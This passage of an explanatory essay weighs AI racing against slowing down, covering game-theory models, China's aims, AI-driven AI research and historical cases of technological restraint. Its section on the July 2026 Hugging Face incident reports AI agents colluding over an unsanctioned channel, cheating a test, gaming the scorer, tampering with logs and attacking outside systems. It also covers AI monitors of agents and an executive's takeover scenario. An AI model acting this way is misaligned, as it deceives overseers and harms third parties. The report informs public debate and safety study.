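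Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other game by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because a race makes a catastrophe more likely. After this change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring extra benefits, including a lower risk of war. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters. The disagreement is therefore about whether a state would rather be the only one racing towards a dangerous technology or live in a world where nobody is.

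*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out when each answer is right. It assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and that a safe victory is worth 1. If a state is sure to win by racing and sure to lose to a careful rival by pausing, and losing is worth nothing, it should race unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If losing is worth 0.3, because the winner is not very hostile and some of the benefits spread, the threshold drops to 3.7.

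In the full model, both states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, in some cases each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. This last case is the biggest problem for proposals that the United States slow down first.

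Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing because more officials, scientists and voters worry about losing control of AI. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. But their model also shows why a government that is relaxed about the danger will race.

### The case for racing

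The argument for racing depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. AI that could do AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems quickly builds a better one, so a modest lead could become unbeatable. He feared that if China developed superintelligence first, the result could be totalitarian rule that might never end.

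In response to safety concerns, Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a "healthy lead" can spend some of it on extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, while a country with a rival close behind cannot. In his view, the United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Supporters also argue that researchers learn most about alignment by studying the most capable systems, and that these systems can help with the research. On this view, slower development would slow progress on safety and delay cures for diseases and other benefits.

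The strongest case for racing holds even if racing is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of why a state might do it. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk, even though doing so endangers everyone's lives.

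This view has had official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, when warnings about human extinction were in the news.

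Some company leaders have changed their emphasis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he called for developing AI abilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported the idea.

### The case against racing

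Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that those assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, China's leaders have a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. They could attack data centres with cyberweapons or missiles, hoping the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this danger, and none of them supports the case for racing. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might try to hide its project, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close, and neither side would have a comfortable lead to use for safety work.

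Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the race also raises the stakes of the existing dispute over the island.

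Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose the race, and that a race could end with nobody in control of the AI. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes either that China would accept a regime designed in Washington or that the United States could disarm China without unbearable consequences. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, but they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

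Winning the race might not protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would greatly raise the risk of the kind of domestic coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A race makes such a coup harder to prevent, because the project to build the AI would have to be quick and secret.

A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a test does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better AI may help with alignment, but it will do much less to speed up legislation or a treaty with China.

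The winner may not gain a decisive advantage either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may depend more on the size of the gap between systems than on reaching a certain level of ability, as is usually assumed. A system at level 30 might then dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large gap would be hard to maintain while rivals could copy published methods or steal a model's weights. A superintelligence would also need factories to build drones and missiles, and robotics has progressed slowly. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

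An intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead before rivals could react. But people would also have the least time in that situation to check what the AI was doing, so the leader might not stay in control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive advantage is possible but less likely than supporters of racing think.

These doubts also weaken the argument about war, since China has less reason to attack a project that will not let the United States dominate it. The critics still have a strong case against racing to superintelligence, because the race is extremely dangerous if superintelligence would be decisive and there is less to win if it would not. This case does not apply to ordinary competition in AI. A country can want better chips, more productive factories and a modern army without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, a distinction Katzke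 and Futerman also make.

The critics have not fully answered the 10% and 20% example. Their best reply is that the 20% is not fixed. If an agreement with reliable inspection cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would choose to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens. They think no government is in that position, which makes China's intentions very important.

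### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the country's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Mint also reported that Chinese leaders did not intend to slow down while they were behind, and that some engineers at the country's top laboratories saw an existential threat from AI as distant because American models were still ahead of theirs.

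There is much less evidence of a state project to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public talk of beating the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Many of these are technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation.

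Chinese companies' willingness to publish their models' weights also suggests that their government doesn't expect the leading model to bring world domination, since it would probably have stopped them if it did. In 2026 the developers of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, published it for anyone to download. Official plans put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy and on making chips at home. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, boasts that over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers have adopted AI. The newspaper's figures need some caution, but they show that the government wants to be proud of how widely AI is used.

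Some Chinese companies have greater ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to train itself entirely, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and that this could change quickly.

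Chinese officials have become more open about the danger. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, apparently referring to American limits on chip exports. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

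The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Days later, after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails.

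It is unclear how much weight to give the essay. It sharply criticizes unilateral export controls and, as jacquesthibs notes, does not call for slower development. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese leaders see superintelligence only as an opportunity. A government that fears losing control has a reason to want an agreement, even with a country it distrusts.

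Public evidence suggests that China is trying to catch up with the United States and put AI to practical use, not racing to build superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because the same chips, engineers and models would serve either purpose, and a country that is catching up might see an American pause as its chance to take the lead. China could also have a secret superintelligence programme, although one large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

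American policy could also change China's aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races because it expects its rival to race may lead the rival to start. So far the United States has been inconsistent, promising to win the race while loosening export controls to let some of Nvidia's H200 chips go to China.

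## Whether AI is advancing faster than safeguards

In the models of racing, a company chooses how fast to develop AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. But the pace may also depend on AI itself, because companies now use AI to do AI research. If better AI makes that research faster, progress could accelerate until the people who test AI systems and write laws can no longer keep up. They will have more time if the research runs into limits.

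### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The idea predates the technology. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

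A simple model shows what an explosion would require. Let A be the level of AI software and R all the research that has gone into it so far. Suppose A is proportional to R^r, where r measures how much research improves the software. If r is 0.7, doubling R makes the software about 1.6 times as good, and if r is 1.2, about 2.3 times as good. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so R grows at a rate proportional to A.

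Each time A doubles, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
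|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 7 years | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 2 months | about 3 years |

When r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose inspectors need three months to examine the software after each doubling. If r is 1.2, they can keep up through the seventh doubling, about two and a half years after the start, and then fall further behind with each one.

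The model's biggest omission is hardware. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a million copies of a brilliant AI researcher would still have to share the same data centres. If research speed depends equally on the AI's thinking and on a fixed supply of chips, doubling A makes research only 1.4 times as fast. With r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion. An explosion would require r above 2. Better software might ease this limit by making each experiment cheaper to run.

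The model also assumes that AI does all the research work. If AI did nine tenths of it instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The value of r may also fall over time, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first.

Some of the omitted factors could speed progress up instead. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 economics paper, models two feedback loops that could offset diminishing returns. In the first, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Both loops would probably be slower than the one in software, since a chip factory takes years to build.

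### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, gives the most detailed public figures. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in March and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, less than 1% in February.

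"Led" here means AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and 26% of the work is at this level. More than 90% is at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

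The company graded itself using Slack messages and other work records, and it calls the index a prototype. The index also measures the share of work that AI leads, which is different from how much faster the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and staff did everything else at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup is probably higher because Claude also speeds up much of the remaining work, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

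In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they were producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

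People are not very good at judging their own productivity. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic's February case that its models were safe on this count. METR said that Anthropic had used weak survey evidence and overlooked the acceleration that could come before full automation.

By August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If staff really produce three or four times as much while research goes less than twice as fast, something other than staff time is limiting it. The obvious candidate is computing power for experiments, which would fit the version of the model that includes chips.

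METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI's help explained much of the change (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic's August figure compared it with a company that had no AI, so the two do not contradict each other.

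The result might not apply to messier work that cannot be graded automatically. Earlier progress might also have been larger than the records show, which would make the recent speed-up look too big. Outsiders cannot check either possibility. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This problem will come up again because the best evidence of how fast AI is improving often also shows developers how to speed it up.

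Claude is weakest at deciding what to work on. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

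AI models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see what happened next, compared the answers. The best model from November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The improvement over those five months is more informative than the level, which doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff because the company picked moments when the human had gone wrong.

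Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less to AI progress than people think, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from making systems bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether current methods can produce an AI with a great researcher's judgement, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress first.

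Jack Clark, another of its co-founders, sees at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without any human involvement. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) calls this a reluctant view. In September he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and others in signing GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They say only a few thousand people do frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less, even allowing for diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

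The signatories, who wrote in a personal capacity, do not claim that an explosion is certain. They accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Their evidence for the current pace also includes Anthropic's 26% figure, so the paper is less independent of the companies than the list of names suggests. Planning on the assumption that the signatories are wrong would still be reckless.

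### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much larger than the first reports suggested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had been testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The main one was a highly capable research model kept for internal use. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that they had acted against the goals of their tasks, partly by communicating through unauthorised channels.

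The research groups METR and Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, had used an unsanctioned message board to work together. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the entire test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

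Dario Amodei considers this one of two reasons to slow down, along with recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

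Amodei's forecast is his own untested judgement. Yann LeCun blames the break-in on a poorly secured test environment. A more secure one would probably have prevented it, but would not have removed the models' tendency to cheat or to cooperate in cheating. For later models to do useful work, companies will have to give them more access than an isolated test allows.

Anthropic already uses AI to monitor its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. These safeguards can work at the speed of the agents, unlike human inspectors.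 But AI does nearly all of the checking, and the number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through.

### Whether slow adoption limits the harm

Some people think the speed of AI research matters much less than it seems to, because a technology changes the world only when people put it to use. Hospitals, courts and power companies take years to adopt new tools, even good ones. The best-known defenders of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it "AI as normal technology". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that even Anthropic thinks real-world bottlenecks would still determine how quickly people felt the effects.

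Slow adoption is a good reason to expect job losses and the gradual loss of influence to take longer than the graphs of AI ability suggest. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks, and the hard part then became fixing them quickly enough. Slow adoption can make this danger worse, because an attacker can use such a model on the day it becomes available, while a defender has to wait for thousands of organisations to install a fix. A biological attack is different, since the attacker would still need materials and laboratory work.

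Loss of control can occur before customers use a model. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage in July. A coup by people with exclusive access to the best AI would not need wide adoption either. If these are the main risks, the capabilities of AI inside the companies are the right thing to watch.

### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2023, and his objection was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do all of these things, and he thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from them. He thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers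 even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they used the time well.

A slowdown suits Anthropic much better in 2026, when it is one of the leaders, than it did in 2023, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. That is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it can still be right, and July's incident supports it. Researchers learned more about how agents cheat together from those few days than they could have learned from any amount of work on GPT-4, which was not capable of cheating in this way.

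Amodei's question had an answer even in 2023. The open letter called for laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Laws take even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei complains that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. An earlier start would have helped with that. He replies that rules written in 2023 might have missed the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. That is plausible for detailed rules on testing, but much less so for the inspectors, emergency plans and channels of communication with Beijing that any rules would need.

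Another problem with waiting to slow down is that next year's models will teach researchers even more, so companies could use the same reasoning to put off a slowdown forever. At some point, though nobody knows exactly when, models will be too dangerous to study by trial and error. This favours slowing somewhat early and losing some time, because a company that slows down too late may not get another chance.

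Companies that say they need more time for safety research could start by giving it more of their computing power. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of its computing power for AI research. Doubling that share to 12% for one year, with no delay, would add as much computing power for safety as an extra year at 6%. Some work would still take time, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use, passing a law or building tools to check compliance with an international agreement.

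### What delay would cost

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the model of teams that cut corners, studied this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He sees developing superintelligence as more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than the Russian roulette Bengio describes, because everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

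A simplified example weighs the deaths during a delay against the reduction in risk. About 0.75% of the world's people, around 60 million, die each year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would immediately end all death, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people alive now count. During a one-year delay, 0.75% of humanity would die, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10% today, a year's delay would have to lower it to about 9.3%. If the first year of delay would cut the risk by 2 points, the second by 1 point and the third by half a point, the best delay is two years.

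By this measure, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's view of the danger could easily expect that, but someone who thinks the risk is already below 0.75% could not, because even removing it completely would not justify the delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be 0.5% of the population, which is less than a year's deaths. This comparison understates the case for waiting because the survey question counted only deaths.

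The assumptions strongly favour speed. Superintelligence would not end death immediately. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, according to Amodei, who expects AI to overload the agencies unless they change. If approval is the bottleneck, a slower flow of new drugs would cause far fewer than 60 million deaths a year, and faster approval could make up for some of the delay. AI well short of superintelligence could also do much of the medical research, and could continue to do so if frontier development slowed.

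Counting future generations means that a much smaller cut in risk would justify delay. If a catastrophe would prevent the lives of 100 times as many people as are alive today, a year's delay would be worth it for a cut in risk of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The interests of people alive now also differ by age. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, and an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance, so on purely selfish grounds the older person should want superintelligence much sooner.

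### Whether a pause would lead to a sudden jump

Critics of pauses also worry about a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could have used for training but did not. Chips would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If a fixed budget bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year, it would buy 2.7 times as much after three years. Companies would probably also buy many more chips to run their existing models. When the pause ended, they could train a model far more capable than the last one in a single step, without anyone having had a chance to study models of intermediate capability.

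AI Impacts looked at whether other technologies had built up a similar overhang and answered "No." One of its readers made the best objection to this test. Many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so no overhang builds up when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whatever AI companies do. The history of other technologies is therefore weak evidence for or against an overhang in AI.

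This argument is limited because, at worst, spare hardware lets developers return to roughly where they would have been without the pause, and everyone has still had the extra years. The jump in capabilities after a pause is dangerous if people waste those years, or if the new systems differ so much from the earlier ones that the safety work no longer applies. A rule that let training runs grow a little each year, instead of stopping them completely, would let developers use up the spare hardware gradually.

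Recursive self-improvement makes the overhang more worrying. After a long pause, a company could use its new chips to run automated researchers and their experiments, which would remove the limit most likely to keep self-improvement slow. A pause that doesn't limit chip production therefore becomes riskier as AI does more of the research, and companies that pause only once research is nearly automated would see the largest jump in capabilities when they resumed.

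## Whether the development of superintelligence is inevitable

Extra time is only worth arguing about if someone can slow AI development. Many people doubt that anyone can, and often say that superintelligence is inevitable. People use the word to make four different claims, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Whatever people can build, someone will build | A feasible, valuable technology that everyone has left alone for decades |
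| No single company or country can stop it | One actor that controls something all the others need, or whose decision to stop leads the others to stop |
| It is already too late to stop | Evidence that governments could still find and limit what dangerous AI requires |
| Calling it inevitable serves those who build it | Signs that such talk has no effect on policy, or that people with nothing to gain from AI spread it just as much |

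A chief executive may be right that one company can't stop AI, but the audience may conclude that nobody can, which is a different claim. Developers may also benefit from saying that superintelligence is inevitable, but that doesn't show whether it is true.

Without a date, the claim that whatever can be built will be built is impossible to refute, because someone might always build the thing next century. The question that matters for policy is whether people could avoid building superintelligence for a few decades, and history can help answer it.

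### How competition selects technologies

Historians and philosophers have long argued about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Allan Dafoe, who wrote about the subject as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained his position on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. Writers in the 1960s and 1970s described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later historians studied the development of bicycles and aircraft, found rival designs and many dead ends, and concluded that people's choices shape technology.

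Dafoe thinks both groups are partly right, but at different scales. People in a single laboratory make choices, while over centuries patterns appear that no one chose. Engineers could also predict years ahead how fast transistors would shrink.

He attributes the patterns to competition for wealth and military power. Any group can decline to adopt a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or fall behind. His main example is Japan, whose rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. Some historians doubt that guns disappeared as completely as this story suggests, but Japan did fall far behind in weaponry for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

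Competition of this kind favors some abilities over others, but it doesn't make any particular event certain. Some industrial power was very likely to force Japan open eventually, but it didn't have to be the United States, or happen in 1853. Dafoe also thinks breakthroughs become likely only in certain periods. The main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing power, and once it was cheap, any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. So one laboratory that refused to build advanced AI would probably not delay it by much.

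The argument that competition makes a technology inevitable is weaker for superintelligence. Competition rewards technologies that strengthen the people who use them, and an AI that escaped its owner's control would not do that. The pressure to build superintelligence also depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger, because people respond to the competition they foresee. A government that expected to lose control would feel little pressure to build it, but one that wrongly expected to keep control would feel the full pressure and learn of its mistake too late.

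Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks the economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited.

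Her examples are better evidence for delay than for permanent restraint. Penicillin was eventually developed, and it took a world war to get it into mass production, as Dafoe would expect. Still, even a short delay could be valuable with AI, and penicillin was delayed for eleven years without anyone trying.

### Cloned people and supersonic airliners

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, European governments began signing a ban on cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a prohibition. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible. As far as anyone knows, no one has done it, even in the United States, which has no federal law against it. The nearest thing to a breach was in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited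 the genes of babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

The restraint on human cloning refutes the claim that people build whatever they can, at least over three decades. Grace points out that countries have no explicit agreement against genetically modifying people, yet they hold back even though it might make them more competitive. Scientists in many countries regard the work as disgraceful, and AI researchers could come to feel the same way about superintelligence. But the commercial incentive is stronger for AI, because a better model earns money within weeks, while a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up and would make nobody rich.

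The United States dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner, then a matter of national prestige, and lost little by it. President Kennedy committed the country to building one in 1963, partly because Britain and France were developing Concorde and the Soviet Union had its own project. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, after a campaign against its noise and cost, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

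Like Concorde, AI needs enormous sums and a few specialised manufacturers, and its data centres annoy their neighbours as noisy aircraft did. But AI has eager customers, while few people could afford Concorde's fares. Some people also fear that a rival could use AI to dominate the world, which no one feared of an airliner. Even the ban on supersonic flight over land, which had lasted half a century, came under pressure once companies working on quieter aircraft hoped to make money, and in June 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift it.

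### Agreements between rivals

Unlike cloning and Concorde, four other cases needed considerable cooperation between enemies, and in each of them no country could have solved the problem alone.

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, but world production later rose again. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which every country has now joined, and production of the gases it covers has fallen by about 99%. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had opposed regulation but supported limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

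Like CFC production, the AI industry has a few large producers and poses a danger that crosses borders. Superintelligence would be easier to regulate if it had a substitute. AI well short of superintelligence could supply many of the same benefits, but companies do not expect it to earn as much. Scientists can also detect a banned gas by sampling the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

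The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for trusting a rival. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

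A state could hide AI research in the same way, inside work that looks ordinary, although the data centres needed for training would be much harder to hide. The Americans could tolerate being cheated because they had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a state that was cheated for twenty years would be unable to recover.

The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to proposals for an international superintelligence project. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and give up its own bombs once the controls were working. Under the plan, no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Talks stalled, and the Soviets tested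 a bomb in August 1949.

Each side thought the sequence the other proposed would leave it exposed, and the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb. A leader in AI would meet the same suspicion if it offered to share control only after it had won. Agreement might be easier with superintelligence, because the technology itself might endanger both sides. The two governments did not share such a danger in 1946, when nobody thought a bomb might escape from the country that built it.

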